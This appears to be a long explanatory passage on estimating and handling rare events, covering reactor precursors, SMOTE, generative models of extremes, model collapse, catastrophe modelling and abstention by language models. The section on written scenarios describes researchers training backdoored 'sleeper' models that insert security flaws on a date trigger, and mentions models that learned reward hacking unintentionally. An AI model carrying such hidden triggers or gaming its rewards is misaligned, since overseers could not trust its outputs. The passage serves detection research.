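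The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts a number on this ambiguity. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how likely each serious incident at a reactor was to end in damage to the core. Analysts take the equipment that failed as failed, and give everything else its usual chance of failing. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is broken. If the second generator has a 5% chance of failing, and the staff then have a 2% chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is

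5% × 2% = 0.1%

The programme counts an incident as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Commission's analysts put the probability of core damage at about 0.6%.

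Adding up these probabilities gives a rough estimate of the accident rate:

accidents per reactor-year ≈ (sum of the probabilities for all precursors)/(reactor-years observed)

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. From that alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three core-damage events per 1,000 reactor-years. Now suppose the record also contains one precursor that had a 1% chance of leading to core damage, five that had a 0.1% chance and fifty that had a 0.01% chance. These probabilities add up to 0.02, so the estimated rate is one in 50,000 reactor-years, which is 150 times lower than the upper limit.

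The extra precision comes from the probabilities assigned to the defences that did not fail, so it depends on those probabilities being accurate. Half of the total in the example comes from a single incident. Multiplying the chances of separate failures is also wrong if one cause can produce them all. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami it set off flooded most of the emergency generators.

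### Whether small accidents predict large ones

In 1931, the American safety engineer H. W. Heinrich proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused no injury. Many companies took this to mean that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. Critics object that small and large accidents can have different causes: handrails stop people falling down stairs, for example, but don't stop a tank from overflowing.

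An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in March 2005. In 2007, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were well protected against fires and explosions, though those injuries were mostly unrelated to such accidents.

Other small incidents at the same refinery were closely related to the explosion, which began when flammable liquid overflowed from a vent stack. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same system had been involved in eight earlier releases between 1994 and 2004. Counting those releases, rather than falls and cuts, would have given a safety manager a useful warning.

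The strongest support for using near misses as evidence comes from nuclear power. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor from the same manufacturer was running at 97% power. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted. Engineers at the manufacturer had written memos about the 1977 incident, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not received the warning.

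Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested comparing driverless cars with human drivers by counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take about a million miles. Seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes in a driverless car from becoming fatal. Using crashes in place of deaths assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to kill as a human driver's.

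Waymo's figures suggest that the proportion does change. Human drivers would have had about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo had 61. Waymo had only three serious crashes, so its true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 300, but the types of crash have changed too. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. Rear-end collisions made up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's.

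In this case, estimating serious crashes from minor ones would have made Waymo look more dangerous than it was. The same method could also make a car look safer than it is, since a car that drives at speed into a closed lane full of workers might have no minor crashes there before it has a fatal one.

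## Synthetic data for missing events

A near miss is informative because it really happened. When the record contains too few near misses, developers can create synthetic data, which are examples that come from a simulator, a generative model or a writer instead of from the world. These examples are cheap, and a developer can produce as many synthetic hurricanes as the budget allows. But the source of the information in a synthetic hurricane limits what a system can learn from it.

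| Method | Source of its information | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Recorded cases of the rare event | More cases between the recorded ones |
| Physical simulation | Laws of physics, measurements of terrain or materials | More severe events, if the same laws and conditions apply |
| Generative model | Training records, plus assumptions in its design | New combinations of familiar features |
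| Written scenario | What the writer knows | New kinds of event, without reliable frequencies |

### Filling in between recorded cases

The best-known method of interpolation is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which dates from 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted more than 34,000 works that cite it. SMOTE takes a rare example x, picks one of the five rare examples most similar to it, x′, and creates

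new example = x + λ × (x′ − x)

where λ (lambda) is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one recorded flood reached 3 metres after 80 mm of rain, and another reached 5 metres after 120 mm. With λ = 0.25, SMOTE creates a flood of 3.5 metres after 90 mm. No value of λ gives a flood above 5 metres, so the method is useless for record-exceeding events. It can also create impossible cases. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, warns that blending two patients' laboratory values may describe a patient who could not exist.

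For rare events within the record, the benefit depends on the model. Intharah and colleagues describe an independent comparison on 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised decision trees' average chance of ranking a rare case above a common one from 81% to 88%. That comparison left out stronger methods. When Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many trees, SMOTE did not significantly improve the ranking. Lowering the probability at which the model raises an alarm balanced missed events and false alarms better than SMOTE did.

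SMOTE can also distort a model's probabilities. Suppose 1% of patients die, and a developer adds synthetic deaths until deaths and survivors are equally common. This multiplies the odds of death by 99. A model that learns the new data perfectly will predict a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk is 1%, and an 84% risk for one whose true risk is 5%. A hospital that compares these predictions with a threshold based on the consequences of each kind of error will treat far too many patients as high-risk.

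The damage is often smaller than this. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets and measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. SMOTE widened the gap by only 0.009. Discarding common cases was much worse. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, it widened the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because so few training examples remained. Recalibrating the finished model reduced the gap by up to 66%. Dividing the odds by a fixed factor did not correct the error from SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are.

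Evidence from hospitals is less favourable. Intharah and colleagues cite a study of ten clinical datasets, with more than 600,000 patients, in which SMOTE and random resampling consistently worsened calibration and did not systematically improve ranking. None of the 71 experimental studies in their main collection measured calibration.

Another common mistake makes synthetic data look better than they are. If a developer runs SMOTE before setting aside a test set, some synthetic training cases will lie between real training cases and real test cases, so the model has in effect seen part of the test. Researchers who re-examined studies of premature birth found more than 20 with near-perfect scores that fell sharply once they split the data first. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE contain this mistake.

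### Calculating events from physics

A flood simulator can go beyond the record because it calculates what water will do. It divides the land into cells and moves forward in short time steps. At each step, it uses the slope of the water surface and the roughness of the ground to work out how much water flows between neighbouring cells, then updates the depth in each one:

new depth = old depth + rain + inflow − outflow

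A simulator can double the rain and calculate the resulting flood even if no flood of that size has been recorded, because water still runs downhill and none of it disappears. But a simulator includes only the processes its builders thought of. If it treats a levee as permanent, it will never produce a flood in which the levee breaks.

Extreme events can also be scarce in simulated data if the simulator's inputs come from the historical record. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) describes a training set of 113 historical storms, each run through a flood simulation covering 121 hours. Most of the storms had return periods of 2 to 25 years. The simulator could have calculated the effects of a much heavier storm, but such storms are rare in the historical record.

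### Why a generator's tail comes from its design

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. In one widely used kind, the diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real examples in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to reverse those steps. To create a new rainfall map, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

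Such a model can combine familiar features in ways that never occurred together, but it cannot show how a storm twice as severe as any in its data would behave unless the milder storms or the model's design contain that information. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) makes the general point that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee about them needs extra assumptions.

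For many generators, the design itself determines the shape of the tail. They draw random noise Z from a bell curve and turn it into an output f(Z) with a neural network f. Standard networks are Lipschitz, which means that changing the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d, for some fixed number L. If M is the median output, then, as Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain,

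P(f(Z) > M + t) ≤ P(a standard bell-curve value > t/L)

The proof starts from the inputs that give an output of M or less, which make up at least half of the noise. Any input that gives an output above M + t must be at least t/L away from all of them. A theorem about bell curves in any number of dimensions shows that the amount of noise that far away is largest when a flat boundary divides the noise in half. That amount equals the ordinary bell-curve tail beyond t/L.

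Suppose a generator of daily rainfall has a median of 10 mm and an L of 20 mm. It produces more than 70 mm on at most one day in 740, and more than 130 mm on at most one day in a billion. If real rainfall had a power-law tail with an exponent of 2, days above 130 mm would be only 3.4 times rarer than days above 70 mm.

A larger L loosens the limit, so a network can match every storm on record and still be wrong about storms outside that record. The same reasoning applies to a diffusion model if every step is Lipschitz, although L may be enormous. In practice, the limit therefore matters most for events well outside the data.

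Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto GAN*, demonstrated the problem with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to make their output indistinguishable from real data. They trained one on data with a power-law tail, but gave it noise from a fixed range. Every value it generated was between −15 and 15, though the true distribution has no limit. Their remedy was to give the network noise that already has a power-law tail:

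Z = (U^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, and ξ is the shape parameter from extreme value theory. With ξ = 0.5, Z exceeds 18 once in 100 draws and 198 once in 10,000. The corresponding values for a bell curve are 2.3 and 3.7. Ordinary networks pass the shape of this tail on to their output, unless the output is bounded. Compared with bell-curve noise, the new noise cut the error in the tail by about half on Wikipedia page views and by about two-thirds on the times between keystrokes.

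Huster and colleagues estimated ξ from the training data before they trained the network, so their generator is subject to the same uncertainty that made the return period of the Maiquetía storm hard to calculate. If that estimate is wrong, the network will produce detailed, realistic examples with the wrong frequencies.

*Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) applied a similar idea to diffusion models, using noise from the Student-t distribution, which also has a power-law tail. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) compared three kinds of noise in a generator of rainfall data, with errors measured relative to the true values for the heaviest 0.1% of rainfall.

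| Noise | Error in frequency | Error in average amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 97% | 25% |
| Student-t | 89% | 15% |
| Shape learned from the data | 76% | 6% |

The learned noise removed most of the error in the amount of extreme rain, but the frequency was still badly wrong.

A model may generate a tail that looks accurate without having learned much about real extremes. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Radial Tail Repair*, ran two heavy-tailed diffusion models with and without their trained networks. For hourly rainfall in 150 cities, the tails were nearly the same either way, so they came mostly from the built-in noise. For wildfire sizes, both networks learned something about the tail from the same number of training examples, 25,000. A fire's size is a single number, whereas a rainfall example has 150 interdependent numbers, so a network can learn much more about the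 wildfire tail from that many examples.

Cherkaoui and colleagues suggest leaving an ordinary diffusion model unchanged and stretching its most extreme outputs afterwards. They fit one power law to real extremes and another to generated ones, then enlarge each generated extreme to the size that is equally rare in reality. Suppose the real exponent is 2, the generator's is 4, and real and generated events exceed some threshold equally often. Of the generated events above the threshold, one in 16 is more than twice the threshold. In reality, one in 16 is more than four times the threshold, so the correction doubles the size of a generated event at twice the threshold.

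This greatly improved the tails for rainfall, though for wildfires it sometimes made the largest fires too common. It also keeps the pattern of each event, so a storm that doubles in size still puts the same share of its rain on each city, even if the worst real storms follow different paths. *E4GEN* (2026) similarly argues that heavy-tailed generators for data that change over time produce larger values without modelling the structure of an extreme event.

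### When generators learn from generators

Generated text and images also end up in the training data of later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this can make successive models worse, an effect known as model collapse. They found that the tails of the data distribution, where rare events lie, disappear first.

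Suppose floods happen on one day in 1,000, and a generator that copies frequencies perfectly creates a record of 1,000 days. This record has a 37% chance of containing no floods. A second generator trained only on a record without floods would never produce one, and neither would any of its successors. If each generator learns only from 1,000 days created by the one before, the chance that floods have vanished after ten rounds is about 84%. An event that happens on one day in ten would almost certainly still appear after ten rounds. Real generators also make errors in fitting the data, which can speed up the loss.

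Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model, each time on text generated by the previous version. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on the original text scored 34. Later models scored 20 to 28 points higher when they kept none of that text, but the decline was minor when they mixed in a random 10% of it at each round.

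Later work confirmed that keeping real data makes a large difference. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the original data and added each new batch of generated data to it. Their language models no longer got worse from round to round. In a simpler mathematical model, the error grows by the same amount each round if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i², so the total stays below about 1.64 times the first round's error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites other work in which regularly adding new real data also prevented collapse.

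A model can lose rare features even when its average performance is stable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a face generator on accumulating data, its error rose only slowly and it continued to produce both men and women, but it seemed to stop producing glasses and other accessories.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found that counting how many images are labelled as a rare case can miss the loss of typical examples. They trained a series of image generators on small sets of clothing pictures, mixing fresh real images with generated ones to which they had added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the typical bags and turned some other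 items into vague bag-like shapes. Because much of this damage came from the added noise, the 57% figure is not a forecast for ordinary training.

### Floods for insurers

Insurers need to know how much they could lose in a flood that happens once in 200 years, but reliable weather records cover only about a century. Since the 1980s they have used catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and add up the damage. Generative models can now simulate these disasters much faster. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling* reports that Fathom, a company owned by the reinsurer Swiss Re, trained a diffusion model on about 1,000 years of climate simulations. The model produced tens of thousands of years of weather for the climate expected in 2030. A second model sharpened the maps from 100 km squares to 10 km squares.

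In January 2026, Fathom (2026) said that it and Swiss Re were building sets of flood events covering 50,000 years. A flood with a return period of 200 years would appear about 250 times in each set, with a typical counting error of 6%. In 1,000 years of climate simulations it would appear about five times, with a typical error of 45%. If a generator has learned from only those 1,000 years, most of the extra precision is not real, because generating more years gives a more exact estimate of the generator's own flood rate but does not correct that rate if it is wrong.

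The extra years are still useful for other purposes. For example, an insurer with customers in many towns needs to know which towns could flood together, and a generator can produce many more combinations than the original simulations contained. This works if moderate and severe storms spread across a region in similar ways.

*Using Generative Models to Produce Realistic Populations of UK Windstorms* (2025) shows that two generators trained on the same records can err in opposite directions. One, a diffusion model, produced some of the most realistic-looking storms but smoothed out the strongest winds. Its third most severe storm scored 51 on a severity index, well below any of the ten worst real storms. Another, which combined a diffusion model with a GAN, overestimated severity, producing six storms that scored above 100, including one at 181. An insurer that used only one of these generators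 would not have seen that they disagreed.

Fathom's scientific director, Oliver Wing, has warned that these techniques can "hallucinate some absolute slop", including events that violate the laws of physics. According to The Decoder, one modeller told the *Financial Times* that insurers generally buy the model with the lower loss estimate because it lets them do more business.

### Unusual roads and unfamiliar crashes

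The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) generates driving scenes that respond to the car's actions. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to produce both camera images and data from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a car driving the wrong way.

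The videos give the model information that Waymo's own records lack, much as storms in other oceans helped AI weather models. For example, Waymo can use other people's footage of an elephant even if none of its cars has encountered one. But a video shows what floodwater looks like better than it shows how deep the water is or when a car would start to float. Waymo's demonstrations include no measurements of how closely the scenes match real events or how much training on them improves the car's driving.

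One of the examples was a suburban street under floodwater. The Waymo car drove into real floodwater two months later. Waymo has not said whether that car's software had been trained on such scenes, so the incident can't be used to judge the world model. But it does show that the ability to generate flood scenes doesn't ensure that a car will stop for floodwater.

Financial data make it easier to check a generator, because the record contains several crises. Huster and colleagues trained their GAN on daily price changes of S&P 500 shares from 1999 to 2013. They used less than a tenth of the data for training, so the test data included larger changes than the training data, and the version with power-law noise matched the tail best. But they divided the data at random, so days from the 2008 crisis could be in both sets, and the test measured how well the generator extended the tail of crises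 already represented in its training data.

Testing the generator on an unfamiliar crisis would have meant leaving all of 2007 to 2009 out of its training data. Even a good result would not have been enough for a hedge fund, because the generator produced price changes for one share at a time, and the danger in August 2007 came from many positions losing money together.

### Written scenarios and deliberately bad models

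People can write about events that have never happened. For the bus app, a planner could list possible causes of disruption, such as a strike, a fuel shortage or a cyberattack, along with possible durations and warning times. Five options for each of these three features would give 125 combinations. A language model could write a detailed description of a morning for each combination, and the planner could discard the impossible ones and estimate the delay for each of the rest.

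Of the four methods, only this one can readily introduce a kind of event missing from both the data and the equations. But the delays are the planner's guesses, and an app trained on them will learn those guesses. The number of strikes in the list is also unrelated to how often drivers strike, so if strikes make up a fifth of the training examples, the app may predict one every week.

AI safety researchers use a similar approach when they need examples of a model that secretly behaves badly. They deliberately train a model to do so and call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a simple detector based on the models' internal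 activity predicted when they were about to misbehave. It ranked a bad case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time.

That is strong evidence about planted behaviour, but weaker about behaviour that arises by itself. The researchers had installed a clear trigger, and training may have left an unusually distinct trace of it inside the model. A model that develops bad behaviour through ordinary training might have no single trigger, or might not represent what it is doing as bad. The researchers left open whether their detector would work in such cases.

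Researchers could test whether a detector built using only deliberately trained models also works on natural misbehaviour that developers have already recorded, such as the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI's models learned without anyone intending it. They would fix the detector's settings, then count how many real cases of calculator hacking it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Because natural cases are rare, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones even if the false-alarm rate is low. Success would still be limited evidence about more serious deception, which might look different inside the model.

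### Testing on withheld extremes

The most convincing test of a generator is to remove real extremes from its training data, then compare its output with those extremes. Tsao and colleagues did this with their storm generator, StormGen, which could still produce storms on the scale of Hurricane Harvey. That result is better evidence than a realistic-looking map, especially since FourCastNet failed a similar test.

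But StormGen's inputs, some initial rainfall and a request for a storm with certain characteristics, determine how severe the storm should be. The test therefore supports using StormGen to explore what a Harvey-sized storm might look like, but provides much less evidence about how often one will occur. Tsao and colleagues say the frequency and magnitude of their storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return periods.

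A generator can also pass this test without being useful. To check whether its output helps, a developer can train one forecasting system with the synthetic storms and another without them, then test both on the withheld real storms. The comparison should include a simple alternative, such as a generalised Pareto fit or a lower warning threshold, since SMOTE often looked good until researchers compared it with one. The developer should also withhold whole storms or crises, because if one hour of a hurricane is in the training data and the next is in the test data, the training data already contains most of the information being tested.

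If the record contains no event severe enough to withhold, a developer can test the generator on less severe ones. Suppose a city has 100 years of rainfall records and wants to generate a 1,000-year storm. The developer can train three versions of the generator, excluding storms above the 5-year, 10-year and 20-year levels respectively, and test each on the storms it was trained without. If the errors grow as the generator extrapolates farther beyond its data, the generator is unlikely to be right about the 1,000-year storm. If they stay small, the developer has some reason for confidence, though a new process could still take over in larger storms.

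*Beyond accuracy* (Huang, 2026) suggests comparing AI catastrophe models with physics-based ones for events beyond any record. Marshall, Lucas and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison at Fathom. *Fast emulation of climate models for precipitation and flood impact modelling* reports that the floods from their generator had statistics consistent with those from a climate model. This shows that the generator copies the climate model well, but both would share any error in the climate model's extremes. A comparison with a second climate model that contributed nothing to the training data would be more independent.

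When no such check is possible, an insurer or a city can still use synthetic events without giving them probabilities. An engineer can work out whether a hospital would keep its power in a synthetic flood and, if not, raise the backup generator. This decision requires the flood to be physically possible and the change to be worth its cost. The engineer does not need to know whether the flood comes once in 500 years or once in 5,000, unless the change is so expensive that the difference would affect the decision.

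## Abstaining when the case is unfamiliar

However much synthetic data a developer adds, a system will eventually encounter a case unlike any in its training data. To avoid a bad decision, it can abstain by handing the case to a person or falling back on a safe default, as when a chatbot replies "I don't know" or a car pulls over. Abstaining helps only if the system can identify which cases to hand over and someone is ready to take them.

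### When a guess is worth the risk

Suppose a wrong decision costs C, abstaining costs A, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the chance of error is e, deciding has an expected cost of e × C. The system should therefore decide only if

e × C < A, which means e < A/C

This is Chow's rule, which Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits to a 1970 paper by Chow.

For a phone app that names plants, a wrong name might do 1 unit of harm and asking for a second photo 0.2. The app should answer unless its chance of error is above 20%. For a hospital program, sending home a patient who needed intensive care might do 10,000 units of harm, and asking a doctor to review the case 50. The program should decide alone only if its chance of error is below 0.5%. A program with a 1% chance of error should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

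Doctors make mistakes too. If a review costs d and the doctor is wrong with probability h, abstaining costs d + h × C, and the threshold becomes

e < h + d/C

If the doctor is wrong in 0.3% of cases, the hospital's threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. As the stakes grow, d/C shrinks towards zero, and the choice comes to depend only on whether the program or the doctor is more likely to be wrong. Their chances of error can be close, because a case that is new to the program may also be new to the doctor.

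### Confidence comes from the same data

Chow's rule requires the true chance of error, which nobody knows. A system usually learns to estimate it from the same data it uses to learn everything else, so the estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar cases.

Logistic regression, for example, turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The score grows in proportion to a case's distance from the boundary between the two possible answers. Suppose a patient at the edge of the training data has a score of 2, which gives a probability of 88%. A patient twice as far from the boundary gets 98%, and one five times as far gets 99.995%. The model is most confident about the last patient, even though it has no data on anyone similar. If it refers patients to a doctor only when its estimated chance of error is above 0.5%, it will refer the first two and decide the third case alone.

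Developers can also run several models and abstain when the models' predictions differ. This catches some errors, but all 255 forecasts from the weather models trained without strong cyclones had Hurricane Lee staying moderate.

Moon tested how well error estimates carry over to new questions. The study used labelled trivia questions to correct language models' estimates of whether their answers were right, then had a separate program apply a threshold to those estimates to decide when to abstain. On a second set of questions, chosen to range evenly from popular to obscure subjects, this method did worse at a 75% threshold than giving the models the option to reply "I abstain".

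### Measuring how unfamiliar a case is

A novelty detector measures how far a case is from those the system learned from, regardless of how confident the system is in its answer. A simple version represents each case as a list of numbers, finds the most similar training case, and abstains if the distance to it exceeds a limit. The developer might set the limit so that 1% of ordinary cases exceed it.

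If the bus app was trained on days with up to 15 cm of snow, a morning with 60 cm is far from all its examples, and the detector will flag it. The detector will not flag the drivers' strike, because it responds only to differences in the features it measures.

Adding features does not solve this, because with enough of them nearly every case looks new. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that is hard for an event nobody has imagined.

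False alarms are another problem, as they are for warnings of financial crises. If 100 cases in a million are truly novel, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the rest, fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags will be correct. A person who reviews every flag may stop paying attention before a correct one arrives. Even a truly novel case may be harmless, since a model can still do well on it, as GraphCast did with the Dubai storm.

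### A guarantee about the average case

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onwards, gives a guarantee without relying on a model's own confidence. Suppose the bus app's developer holds back 99 rides from training, has the app predict how long each one took, and records the errors. If the 90th smallest error is 8 minutes, the app can turn its next prediction of 35 minutes into a range of 27 to 43 minutes. At least 90% of such ranges will contain the true time.

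The proof requires the rides to be exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new ride's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, and has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. In general, with n held-back cases and a target coverage of c, the developer uses the error with rank

k = (n + 1) × c, rounded up

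The method works for any model, but a poor model will have wide ranges. When the answers are categories, the method gives a set of plausible categories, and the system can abstain if the set contains more than one.

The guarantee covers all cases together, including those where the system abstains. Suppose a system with 90% coverage handles 1,000 cases and abstains on 400 because their sets contain several answers. If all 400 sets include the right answer, the 100 permitted errors all fall among the other 600 cases. The system is then wrong on about 17% of the cases it answers.

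Exchangeability fails when conditions change, as they did for France's electricity forecasters during the 2020 lockdown. Their errors became roughly five times as large. If errors follow a bell curve and grow that much, a range that used to contain the true value 90% of the time will contain it only 26% of the time.

Even without such a change, good average coverage can hide complete failure in a rare group. The bus app could miss the true time on all four of its snowy rides and still reach 90% coverage overall if it covered 90.6% of the other 596.

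The developer could calibrate snowy rides separately, but there are only four examples, and 90% coverage would require the fifth-smallest error. Coverage of 90% needs at least nine examples, and 99% needs at least 99. With four, the app can either guarantee at most 80% coverage or give a range with no upper limit, which is in effect an honest abstention. But it can abstain this way only if someone has already made snow a separate group, and nobody could have done that for a kind of event that had never happened.

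### Do language models abstain when they should?

Chatbots get many questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. For example, a model is asked how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but is not told the dog's weight. Llama models with 405 billion parameters were hardly better at abstaining than those with 8 billion.

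Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often invented missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers teaches models to always answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it is not.

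*AbstentionBench* found that a good prompt helped considerably, and the models it tested are now old. Later, more specific tests have examined whether models notice when something is unfamiliar, abstain on the right cases, and take the stakes into account.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 plausible but invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", none of which appeared in a large collection of text. When asked whether such a term existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated it as real only 3% of the time. When asked what the term meant, it gave a meaning 35% of the time. For Gemma 3, a smaller model, the figures were 33% and 87%. The models often recognised an invented term when asked directly, but did so much less often when the question assumed the term was real.

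Invented terms are also a useful substitute for rare ones, which are hard to collect in large numbers. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real concepts, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. Jung and Gonen add that chatbots with web search often do better, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. Search helps less with a rare term that appears on a few unreliable pages.

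*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, always with an option to abstain, then repeated the questions with the right answer replaced by another wrong one. On average, this raised abstention by only 5 percentage points. The table gives results for four of the models. We worked out the first column approximately from the published scores.

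| Model | Right, when the right answer was available | Abstained, right answer available | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Lack of knowledge cannot explain most of these results, although a model that did not know an answer could not notice that it was missing, and so might show only a small rise. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra chose the right answer about twice as often as guessing would, yet almost never abstained after Wilcox and colleagues removed it. ChatGPT Astra was much more cautious, but it still chose a wrong answer on 26 of every 100 questions when the right answer was missing, compared with about 3 of every 100 when it was available. No Arctic experts checked the questions, so some of the "wrong" options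 may be defensible.

Models are also poor at noticing that a request is ambiguous. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues removed the detail that identified the subject of each of 142 factual questions. Five openly available models asked for clarification 34% of the time and answered the rest. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models directed robots based on images. They abstained on 41% of tasks with a missing object, but on only 3% of tasks where the instruction could refer to several objects, such as "throw away the bottle" when there are two.

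To test whether models respond to the stakes, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the scoring rule in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention scores 0, a model that is right with probability p should answer only if

p − L × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

This is Chow's rule again, with a threshold of 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Four leading models from late 2025 abstained more as the threshold rose, but at both penalties they scored below the zero they would have got by never answering.

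Moon found that smaller open models barely responded to the threshold. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the 91% would have concluded that these models were cautious, when they were mostly responding to the wording.

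Abstention is at least partly trainable. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with only 4 billion parameters learned to judge its own confidence about as well as leading models. Kalai and colleagues used a simpler method, in which each model answered twice and abstained if the answers conflicted. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. But on an ordinary test that gives no credit for abstaining, it lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer competing on such tests would have reason to reject it.

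### Asking for help before a mistake

An abstaining system can also learn from the person who takes over. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often it would have to ask. At each step, their learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe at that step. The chance of avoiding one altogether is the product of these probabilities:

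chance of survival = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where T is the number of steps. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. Ideally, both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help would approach zero as T grows.

In general, a learner cannot guarantee its survival if the share of steps on which it asks its mentor a question approaches zero. There are situations in which the mentor would always survive but such a learner almost certainly would not.

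The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each one, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and a learner can't infer the safe action in one section from the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and each wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A learner that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. It could cover every section by asking 10,000 questions, but a harder problem would have more sections.

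The second result is more hopeful. It applies when the mentor's policy comes from a known family simple enough to learn from examples, such as "brake if the distance is below some value". The learner mostly follows the policy that has best matched the mentor so far, but asks the mentor at random from time to time. It also has a novelty detector, which makes it ask whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the learner is about to take. Under these conditions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks approach zero.

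The learner's questions may become rare very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit that Plaut and colleagues prove on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of steps. With one number, the learner needs a million times as many steps to reduce this limit by a factor of ten. With ten numbers, it needs 10⁴² times as many. A real learner might ask much less often than the limit allows, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

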